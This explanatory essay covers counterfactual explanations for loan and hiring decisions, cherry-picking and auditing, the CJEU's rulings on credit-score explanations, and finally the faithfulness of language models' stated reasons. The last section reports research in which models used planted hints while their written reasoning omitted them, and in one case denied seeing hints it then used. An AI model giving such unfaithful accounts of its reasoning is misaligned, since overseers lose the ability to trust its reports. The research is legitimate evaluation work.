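Most refusals could be reversed by any of several changes, so someone has to choose which to mention. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives lenders a power that few people anticipated. A lender could choose the explanation that leads to the interest rate most profitable for itself. Explanations that focus on what is easiest to change might also hide that a decision depended largely on something the applicant can't change, such as race.

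Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a fictional example. Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. But Bob had also found that she would have got the loan if she had been a man. He claims to prefer explanations that change fewer things, so he should have given her that one.

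Their definition makes the standard explicit. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the models the lender considers and $\mathcal{A}$ its methods for generating explanations. For an applicant *x*, the available explanations are

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) \mid f \in \mathcal{F},\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

where $A_f(x)$ is the explanation that method *A* produces for model *f*. The lender also has a measure of quality, such as having few changes, that ranks the explanations from best to worst. An explanation is *cherry-picked* if it is not ranked first. A true explanation can therefore be cherry-picked, as Bob's was.

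Under this definition, the bank in the first example could give either explanation. Raising income and removing a missed payment each change one input, so they tie if the bank prefers fewer changes. The bank then needs another rule to choose between them. Hinns and colleagues don't count a choice between tied explanations as cherry-picking, but they think frequent ties cast doubt on the measure of quality.

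A lender can also choose the measure after seeing the available explanations. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman earns €25,000 in a temporary job. She would have got the loan if she had been a man earning €28,000, or if she had been 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The first explanation changes two things and the second changes three, so a lender that prefers fewer changes should give her the first. But on a common measure of distance, with each input rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the first is 1.044 away from her and the second is 1.025. A lender that wants to keep her sex out of the explanation can give her the second and say that it always minimises distance, and an auditor who checks the distances will confirm that the second is closer.

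### Can an auditor detect cherry-picking?

Hinns and colleagues tested this on US census records with DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals partly at random. In one test, the lender secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, marital status or family relationship, while claiming to minimise distance. An auditor with the lender's code could recreate the alternatives and see that some were closer. When the lender instead claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but in the first 100, eight explanations were worse than an available alternative.

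Detection is harder when the auditor doesn't know the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons, each between a run that could change any input and a run that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of the comparisons, the restricted run changed fewer inputs on average, so an auditor can't rely on unusually long explanations as a sign that sensitive inputs were avoided. DiCE stops at the first answer that works, and excluding some inputs can happen to lead it to a shorter one.

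An auditor who sees only the explanations can seldom prove anything unless the lender claims to use a simple model. Suppose the lender says it adds up weighted inputs, as the bank in the first example does, but tells some applicants that they would have succeeded with a higher income and others with a lower one. No single formula of that kind could produce both explanations, because a higher income would either raise every applicant's score or lower every applicant's score.

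Even with full access to the code, an auditor who reruns it can confirm that the lender's procedure produces the explanation it gave, but not that the lender didn't try 50 other procedures and discard them. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more faith in preventing cherry-picking than in detecting it afterwards. They want regulators and industries to agree in advance on the methods and measures for each field, with random seeds that the lender can't choose. Barocas and colleagues suggest requiring lenders at least to disclose how they generate explanations, and consider a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

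### Auditing with a single question

Under strict conditions, an auditor can learn from one counterfactual whether a model uses a particular input. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) prove this in *XAudit* for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The auditor sends the company a case, and the company returns its decision and the counterfactual, which is the closest case that would get the opposite decision. The proof assumes that the company answers truthfully and measures distance by the square root of the summed squared differences between the two cases' inputs.

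That measure gave the loan applicant absurd advice, because the case closest by squared distance is also closest by its square root. The advice was to earn 0.0467 thousand pounds more and miss 0.747 fewer payments. The second number is 16 times the first because the bank's weight on missed payments (0.8) is 16 times its weight on income (0.05). For a linear model, the smallest change by this measure that crosses the threshold always changes each input in proportion to its weight, so an input with no weight doesn't change.

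Suppose the bank secretly adds 0.3 to every man's score. A woman who scores −0.6 might still get the short explanation that she would have received the loan with one fewer missed payment. The smallest change by squared distance would include moving her about a quarter of the way from female to male. She can't use this as advice, but it proves to an auditor that the bank's formula includes sex.

Without explanations from the company, the auditor could send pairs of applications that are identical except for sex and see whether any pair gets different decisions. If 1% of all possible pairs would get different decisions, testing about 300 random pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This takes far more work than a single query, but it works for any kind of model.

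The single-query proof doesn't extend to nonlinear models. In a linear model, the shortest route across the threshold has the same direction for every applicant, so the auditor can ask about any of them. But if a bank considers sex only for applicants with three or more missed payments, the closest counterfactual for an applicant with two may just remove a missed payment, and the auditor would have to ask about the right applicant to discover the bias.

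Yadav and colleagues do study one kind of nonlinear model, the decision tree, but with a different kind of explanation, in which the company reveals the path of yes/no questions that led to each decision. In the worst case, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the size of the tree, but it was much smaller in their experiments. For a tree with 552 nodes (its questions and end points), trained on the same kind of census data, it took nine queries on average to discover that the tree used a person's sex, compared with 299 by random testing.

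All of these tests depend to some extent on the company's honesty. If it answers every query with a model other than the one it really uses, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to notice, and they suggest that a trusted third party hold the real model. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may not be, the auditor can submit cases closer to the original than the counterfactual the company gave. If any of them gets the opposite decision, the company's explanation was false. Even honest companies may be reluctant to give exact counterfactuals, because a few of them can reveal enough to copy a model.

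### The applicant's question and the auditor's

The applicant wants to know which changes to the inputs would reverse the decision. An auditor looking for discrimination changes sex or race and checks whether the decision changes. A tool built for applicants would sensibly leave sex out of its search, because advice to change it would be useless to them, but the tool would then omit a result the auditor needs.

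The auditor may also find that a model penalises all women equally but that the penalty changes the decision for only some of them. At the bank that adds 0.3 to men's scores, the woman who scores −0.6 would have scored −0.3 as a man and still been refused. A woman who scores −0.2 would have scored 0.1 as a man and been approved, so she lost the loan because of the penalty.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applies this test to every candidate that a hiring program scores. For each candidate *x*, the auditor resets sex, race and age group to those of the advantaged groups, leaves everything else alone and runs the program again. The result is a shift

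$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{\text{reset}})$$

where *s* is the score. If the decision changes as well, the auditor flags it. A candidate whom the program rejects but would have advanced after the reset counts as harmed.

Barach had no access to a real hiring system, so the study trains a simple model on US census records and treats an income above $50,000 as advancing to the next stage. Education, weekly hours and type of employer stand in for merit. The model also uses sex, race and whether someone is 40 or older, and it advances women at 7.8% of the rate for men.

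Of 14,653 test records, 8.0% got a different decision after the reset, but only 0.90%, or about 130 people, met Barach's definition of harm. The other 7.1% went from advancing to being rejected, which is strange if the reset gives everyone the advantaged traits. The likely reason is age. Barach counts people of 40 and over as disadvantaged because employment law protects them, but older people often earn more, so a model trained on income probably favours them. In a second test, on the COMPAS records from Florida, Barach reset only race. Nearly all the decisions that changed had harmed a black defendant, as the design would suggest.

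Barach reports that the size of the shift identifies changed decisions with a score of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for knowing only whether someone belongs to a disadvantaged group. The score is the chance that a random changed decision has a larger shift than a random unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. It overstates the method's usefulness, because the reset that produces the shift also defines which decisions changed. An auditor who has run the program both ways already knows which ones did. The same problem affects the finding that reviewing the 5% of cases with the largest shifts would uncover 55% of the harmed candidates.

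Barach had earlier measured bias as the share of a candidate's feature attributions that came from sex, race and age. That measure scored 0.265, well below what guessing would score. The share can be large for someone the program would have rejected anyway, and small for someone just below the threshold, where a small effect is enough to cause the rejection.

One harmed candidate scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 after the reset. Barach's itemised explanation attributes 9.8 points of the loss to being female, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to 21.5, a little over half of the 38 points lost, because the items come from a simplified copy of the model. The rerun shows that the candidate lost the place because of the three traits together. An auditor would have to reset only her sex to find out whether it was enough on its own.

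### Can only one trait change?

An applicant who missed a payment could have paid on time without much else in their life being different, but the same isn't true of sex or race. If a female applicant had been born male, she might have studied another subject, worked longer hours or entered a different profession. Changing only the sex on her record may describe a man who doesn't exist, and a program can behave erratically on records unlike any it has learned from.

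Barach accepts that the test measures only how the scoring program uses the traits it receives, not what sex or race causes in the world. This is a good reply to the narrow question of whether the program used a candidate's sex. If changing "female" to "male" on an otherwise identical record turns her rejection into an interview, the program did use it, even though no such man exists. She could reasonably complain about that without any theory of how her life would have gone as a man.

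The reply is weaker when the decision doesn't change. Suppose an employer's program ignores sex but subtracts two points for every year out of work. Changing the sex recorded for a woman will never alter her score. But if she spent three years caring for children, and would not have done so as a man, being a woman lowered her score by six points. To count those points, the auditor must also change her work history, which requires a causal model of how her sex affected her record. Wachter and colleagues cite researchers who define fairness roughly as getting the same decision in a world where the person's race or sex was different.

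Judging by Barach's own figures, such indirect effects can be large. Even with every changed decision replaced by the reset version's, the program still advanced women at 45% of the rate for men, far below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to merit inputs such as education and hours, which differ between men and women in the data. We can't tell from rerunning the program whether an employer should be free to reward long hours, because that is a question about the employer's objective.

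## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

Counterfactual explanations help only people who receive them, and organisations don't always explain their decisions voluntarily. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the firm that had run the check, how it had reached that result. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled in her case on what such an explanation must contain. Its judgment calls her CK.

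CK relied on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. It allows such decisions when a contract with the person makes one necessary, when a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

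Article 15 lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for the person.

### When a score counts as a decision

A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision to refuse her. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to court.

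In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan, which SCHUFA did automatically. On the third condition, the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

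Otherwise OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have given her one, because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores.

The ruling treats a predicted probability as a decision when an action nearly always follows from it, as if the fire alarm's 0.27 were already the decision to sound the siren. The same number would not count as a decision if the lender gave it little weight. An auditor therefore can't tell from the model alone whether Article 22 applies, and has to find out how the lender uses the score.

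### Equal weighting and a very good score

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its decision. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court held that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The ruling became final, but the city council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already complied. CK challenged the council's decision in court because the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

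"Equal weighting" explains little about why a customer was refused. Suppose an agency converts a customer's age, sex and address into separate scores from 0 to 100 and averages them, and a phone company requires an average of at least 65. A customer who scores 80 for age, 70 for sex and 30 for address averages 60 and gets no contract. If she is told only that the three facts had equal weight, she won't know that her address scored just 30 or that 45 would have been enough.

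The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted CK to receive the missing details, including the facts the company had used, its formula, the value it gave her for each fact, and the ranges within which different answers earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to see the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

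CK had good reason to check what Dun & Bradstreet told her. The score it disclosed indicated very good credit, yet the phone company had refused her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information was false. If so, the reasons CK received were easy to understand but unfaithful to the actual assessment.

### What the company has to tell her

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that the customer could require Dun & Bradstreet to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" in effect creates a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful to the process used. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

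The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so the judges said that neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. A company also can't refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complex. An expert might still need the formula to check whether the explanation is true, and the ruling doesn't prevent a company from supplying it as well.

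The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which is an account of how far different data would have changed the result. In the made-up example, the agency could tell the customer that an address worth 45 points would have got her the contract. That is far more useful than "equal weighting", but it leaves out the 30 points she lost for her sex. If one counterfactual is legally enough, a company can choose one that avoids an embarrassing input, as Bob did when he refused Alice a loan.

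The judges also addressed the conflict between CK's good score and the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent the phone company a different profile from the one it showed CK, she could obtain the real one through her ordinary right to see her data. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why the two differed.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the judges held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

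This is a better arrangement than the one Eric Loomis faced in Wisconsin, where Northpointe withheld its weights from both him and the court. A court's expert can compare the explanation with the formula without revealing the formula to competitors, though CK may have to trust the expert's check without being able to repeat it.

### What the customer gained

The CJEU does not decide the underlying dispute, so its ruling clarified CK's right to an explanation but did not provide one. The table compares her rights with her position at the time of the ruling.

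| Purpose | Her rights under the GDPR | Her position in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the reasons | An account of how the company actually used her data | "Equal weighting", and a good score that didn't fit the refusal |
| Correcting errors | Access to her data and credit profile, and correction of mistakes | Perhaps still without the profile behind the refusal |
| Contesting the result | The chance to give her side and challenge the decision | No account of the refusal that she could challenge |
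| Holding someone responsible | Complaints, court action and compensation | A final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law |

Her only clear success came last, and it concerned the company's failure to explain the score. No court had found that the score itself was wrong. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the CJEU's, and the phone contract would have cost her about €640 over that time. Few people would pursue a case for that long over such a sum.

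Later customers may benefit more. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment. If agencies change their standard replies, people who never go to court will get better explanations.

A full explanation would have helped CK mainly to contest the decision, and might have shown her little that she could change. The expert listed CK's date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. She couldn't change her age, and was unlikely to move house for a €10 phone contract. But she could have corrected a wrong address, or argued that her sex should not affect whether she gets a phone.

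Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since taken a narrow view of who can demand this kind of explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. Such companies check scores before letting customers pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score can lead to an automatic refusal. A lower court ruled that this possibility was enough to entitle him to an explanation. In June 2026 the higher court annulled that ruling because the right requires a concrete decision based on the score, and the lower court had not established that there was one.

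CK would pass this test easily because she knew she had been refused. An online shopper may just not see "pay by invoice" at the checkout. That person might have a right to an explanation but no way of knowing that anyone had made a decision.

### The rules in late 2026

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people demand an explanation from an organisation that makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must affect them significantly and, in their view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess creditworthiness are on the high-risk list, though a simple formula that people wrote by hand may not count as AI. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human has the final say.

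The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when Article 86 and most duties for high-risk systems would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. EU lawmakers handled the AI Act changes separately so that they could extend the August deadlines in time, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The changes moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

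It is less clear whether the delay applies to Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties. The article's original date may formally stand, but a company could argue that nobody can use a right concerning high-risk systems until the rules for those systems apply. Article 26(11) sets out a related duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, which would help the online shopper. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, notes that the provisional agreement of May 2026 set new dates for this duty. For now, someone in CK's position would do better to rely on the GDPR.

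The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR so that it was no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed this. Member states then began work on the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of the first compromise had dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. The article appears to be unchanged so far, but negotiators could still bring the proposal back.

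The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. These articles keep strict limits on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity. An organisation can automate other significant decisions more freely, but it must tell people about the decision and let them give their side, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

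The United States has no general right to an explanation, but it has long had specific rules for credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the main reasons, either with the refusal or on request. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score, and "equal weighting" would almost certainly be too vague as well.

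Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that turns someone down because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The company must also disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered the score. This closes the gap that concerned the judges in the SCHUFA case, because the customer gets information about the score from the company. But the company must also tell the customer that the agency did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. So under American law the explanation should come from the company, even where the CJEU would treat the agency's score as a decision.

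### Are people owed an explanation?

The CJEU reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR rights to give their side and contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. A customer who doesn't know that her address counted against her has no reason to check whether the company has the right one. People also can't improve their chances next time if they don't know what lowered them.

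This argument supports a right to information people can use, not a right to know everything about the model, and it is weaker when an explanation wouldn't help anyone respond. It also doesn't rebut the claim by Babic and colleagues, made about donated organs, that people have a stronger claim to a justification than to an explanation. CK probably needed both. She could not dispute whether her address was a fair reason to refuse her a phone until she knew it was the reason.

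Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that the explanations available for opaque models never meet an ethical need. If people can check an output directly, they don't need to know how the model produced it. A doctor who suspects that a mole is cancerous can order a biopsy, and the result matters far more than which part of the photograph influenced the model.

But no test can confirm a hiring decision the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Even if the chosen candidate does well, another applicant may have been better, so the selection criteria themselves need judging. Robbins thinks tools such as LIME and SHAP can't reveal those criteria reliably. He compares using them to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without letting the two committees talk. The tools might show that a loan model relied on race if race was one of its inputs,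 but they could miss a complicated combination of other inputs that stands in for race.

Refusing someone credit is like rejecting a job applicant, because a person who doesn't get a loan never has the chance to repay it. That makes it more important to examine the reasons, and Robbins is right that a poor guess at them could do harm. But he overstates how hard it is to check an explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK that another address would have got her the contract, a court's expert could enter that address and see whether the decision changed. The expert wouldn't need to understand the whole model, although one test could miss a hidden stand-in for race.

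Robbins's objection also applies only to explanations that a second program produces after the decision. He accepts that people can follow the steps of a simple decision tree, and he advises avoiding black-box models wherever people need to understand them. The CJEU's ruling could also push companies toward simpler models, because a company can't comply if its model is too complicated for it to describe the procedure it actually applied. His argument is therefore a better case against accepting weak explanations than against the right itself.

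Another objection is that when an explanation sounds like a person's reasons, it can falsely reassure the reader. CK received such an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, and Jacovi and Goldberg give the similar example of a judge misled by an explanation of a risk score. The danger is greatest when the reader cannot test the explanation. CK knew that a very good score did not fit a refusal, but if the company had sent her a poor score with the same unhelpful words, she might have believed it.

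Human reasons can mislead too. Some people argue for human judges over machines on the grounds that a decision should come with an "aligned explanation", one whose justification matches how the decision was reached. Cox (2026) replies in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that even honest judges often fail to meet this demand when they are unsure what they ought to do.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a landlord has the better legal argument. She also thinks that wrongly evicting the tenant would be much worse than wrongly letting him stay, so she rules for the tenant. Her written opinion may give only the legal argument for the tenant, which she thinks is probably weaker. Every sentence in it could be sound, yet it would omit the comparison of harms that led to her ruling.

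Cox's argument weakens the assumption that people will get a faithful explanation if a human makes the decision, but it doesn't show that they have no right to an explanation.

### The agency, the phone company and the person who signs

The agency or the phone company could be responsible for CK being refused a phone contract, as could an employee if one had reviewed the case. Each controls a different part of the decision.

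The agency chooses the data and calculates the score, so it should answer for a wrong address or a badly built model. Its legal responsibility can extend beyond such errors. In a decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025), Austria's data protection authority found that a company had violated a man's right under Article 22 by automatically calculating a "RiskIndicator" for him and passing it on. The company had also failed to give him the information that the GDPR requires.

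The phone company decides whether to use a score at all and how high to set the threshold, so it is responsible for how it applies a score bought from someone else. If it turned CK down despite a very good score, the fault could be a threshold far too strict for a €10 contract. If the agency sent the company a bad score but showed her a good one, the agency bears more of the responsibility. An auditor would need the score that the agency sent and the rule that the phone company applied to it.

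An employee's signature changes the division only if the employee can change the outcome. Under EU data protection guidelines from 2018, which the CJEU cites on other points, human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The test in the UK's 2025 Act is similarly whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

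An employee who rarely disagrees with the score may still be reviewing cases properly. If an employee reviews 1,000 refusals and overturns four, the score may be very good, or the employee may be approving whatever the computer recommends. To find out, an auditor could add 50 test files in which the score depends on an obvious mistake, such as another person's debts. The employee is reviewing the cases if they catch 45 of these mistakes, but not if they catch only two. A company that handles thousands of similar applications can run this kind of check, whereas nobody could test whether COMPAS had changed Loomis's sentence.

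If the employee really reviews the case and makes the decision without drawing strongly on the score, Article 22 no longer applies, and the customer also loses the GDPR's specific right to an explanation of the logic. The customer may then get a better decision but have a weaker claim to know the reasons for it. Article 86 of the AI Act would partly fill this gap, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output.

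A token review has the opposite problem, because it can shift blame to someone who had little power to prevent the mistake. An employee who must review 1,000 files in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. The Uber operator in Tempe looked away from the road, but investigators also faulted the company for doing too little to prevent such lapses. A company that gives its reviewers so little time should likewise be held responsible for most of the mistakes they miss.

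## Language models that state their own reasons

CK had to rely on a company's account of how its program had scored her. A language model can write an account of its own decisions. Suppose a bank gives the model a loan application and asks for a decision. The model outputs "Refuse" with a stated confidence of 95%, and cites the applicant's two missed payments. The bank could send every applicant an explanation like this at almost no cost, and most people would find it clear. But it may not describe the procedure the model actually applied, and researchers have devised several ways to test whether it does.

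### Token probabilities, stated confidence and written reasons

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program then picks one. An auditor with access to these numbers might see that "Refuse" had a probability of 0.71 and "Approve" 0.28. For an answer *y* made of *T* tokens, following some text *x*, the probability of the whole answer is

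$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Long answers get low probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.36 and a length-adjusted score of √0.36 = 0.6.

The 0.71 is the chance that the model writes "Refuse" after this text, not the chance that the applicant will default. If the bank instructs the model to avoid all risk, "Refuse" could have a probability of 0.99 for someone who would almost certainly repay.

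The model generates the stated confidence of 95% as text, in the same way as the rest of the letter, so it need not match the 0.71. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

A model can write its reasons before or after its answer. Reasons that come first are called a *chain of thought*, and *reasoning models* write a long one, often called their thinking, before the reply that the user sees. Once the thinking ends with "so the bank should refuse", the token probability of "Refuse" is almost certain to be high, even if the thinking could easily have gone the other way. To find out how consistently the model reaches this decision, the auditor has to run the whole process many times. If 70 runs out of 100 end in a refusal, the applicant was partly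 unlucky, and the auditor could not learn that from the 95% or the missed payments.

### Which confidence is better calibrated

Studies differ on whether stated confidence or token probability better predicts whether an answer is right. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, cite one study in which stated confidence did better, one in which token probabilities did better for less common questions, and one in which agreement among repeated answers did better than stated confidence. They suspect that the results depended partly on how researchers took the measurements.

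To find out, they asked five open models, each with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They used four sets of questions, for 20 combinations of model and question set. They then measured the token probability of the same answer twice, once after the question alone and once after the prompt that had produced the answer.

They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

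$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 60 right, and is 50% confident in another 100 and gets 50 right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. The study also measured how often a right answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5.

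| Average over 20 combinations | Calibration error (lower is better) | Right answer scores above wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token probabilities were better calibrated on average, but an error of 0.31 is still very large. The two nearly equal errors had opposite causes, since the average token score was 0.149 after the bare question, which was usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which was always too high. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt reversed which measure was better calibrated. A claim that a model's stated confidence is better or worse calibrated than its token probabilities therefore means little unless the prompt is also reported.

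When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models' stated confidence barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. The effect of the prompt also appeared in four larger models, all smaller than the leading commercial ones.

These tests used questions with known answers. A bank would have to compare the model's confidence with repayments, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Even perfect calibration would not explain why the model refused an applicant.

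### Planting a cue and reading the reasons

In the basic test of a stated reason, an auditor adds information that shouldn't affect the decision, such as a line in the loan file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model approved the loan before and refuses it now, the added line changed the decision. If the stated reasons then include the missed payments but not the manager's expectation, they are incomplete.

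Miles Turpin and three colleagues established this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added features to the prompts to push models towards a particular answer, such as sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which criticizes how people use this result, describes the method as a test of whether the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. If two prompts lead to similar reasoning but different answers, something other than the written reasoning must be influencing the answer.

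The model's decision can vary by chance from run to run, which makes the test harder to interpret. Suppose the model refuses an application in 30 of 100 runs without the manager's line and in 80 of 100 with it. Up to 30 of those 80 refusals might have happened anyway, so it would be wrong to call all 80 explanations unfaithful for leaving out the manager.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time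 and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question and then used one.

### Newer results and the problem of judging them

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. It checked the thinking and the visible reply separately. The figure for "both" below is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

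| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| In both the thinking and the reply | 32.3% |
| Only in the reply | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

An applicant who saw only the reply would learn of the hint in about a third of these cases, while an auditor who could also read the thinking would learn of it in about 88%. A company that hides the thinking therefore withholds the more informative account. The rates varied greatly between models, and for some models and hints, more than 90% of acknowledgements appeared only in the thinking.

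The models, hints and scoring all differed, so the jump from 25% to 88% doesn't show that newer models are more candid. The scores also depend heavily on who or what judges whether a passage acknowledges the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), another hint test, one automated judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another rated 82.6% faithful. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, the judges were 43 percentage points apart. Both ranked the models in the same order, so comparisons within a study are safer than the percentages themselves.

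Planted hints are also becoming less useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that stronger models are less easily swayed by them, which leaves fewer cases to examine. It quotes the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected models' answers that relied on a plainly illogical step without admitting it, then asked the models in a separate conversation to check their own answers for illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its bad answers, but it also wrongly flagged 40 of the other 56. Flagging that often would have caught many of the bad answers anyway, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the model could have noticed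 the problem all along.

### Models that report their own weights

A hint test can reveal an omission, but it can't measure how accurate the rest of the explanation is. To measure that, researchers need to know what drove the decision. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) knew the decision criteria because they had trained the models to use them.

They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options that differed in five ways. "Macbeth", for instance, was shopping for a flat and cared about features such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character always took the option with the higher value of

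$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the option's rating on feature *i* and $w_i$ is the weight. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training never included the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights that the trained models used from 5,000 new choices. Finally, in separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature.

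The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Copies of the models that hadn't been trained on the characters' choices scored only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports weren't simply guesses about what most buyers like. The trained models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because those weren't in the conversation. When the researchers trained the models further on examples of correct reports, the correlations for other characters rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled.

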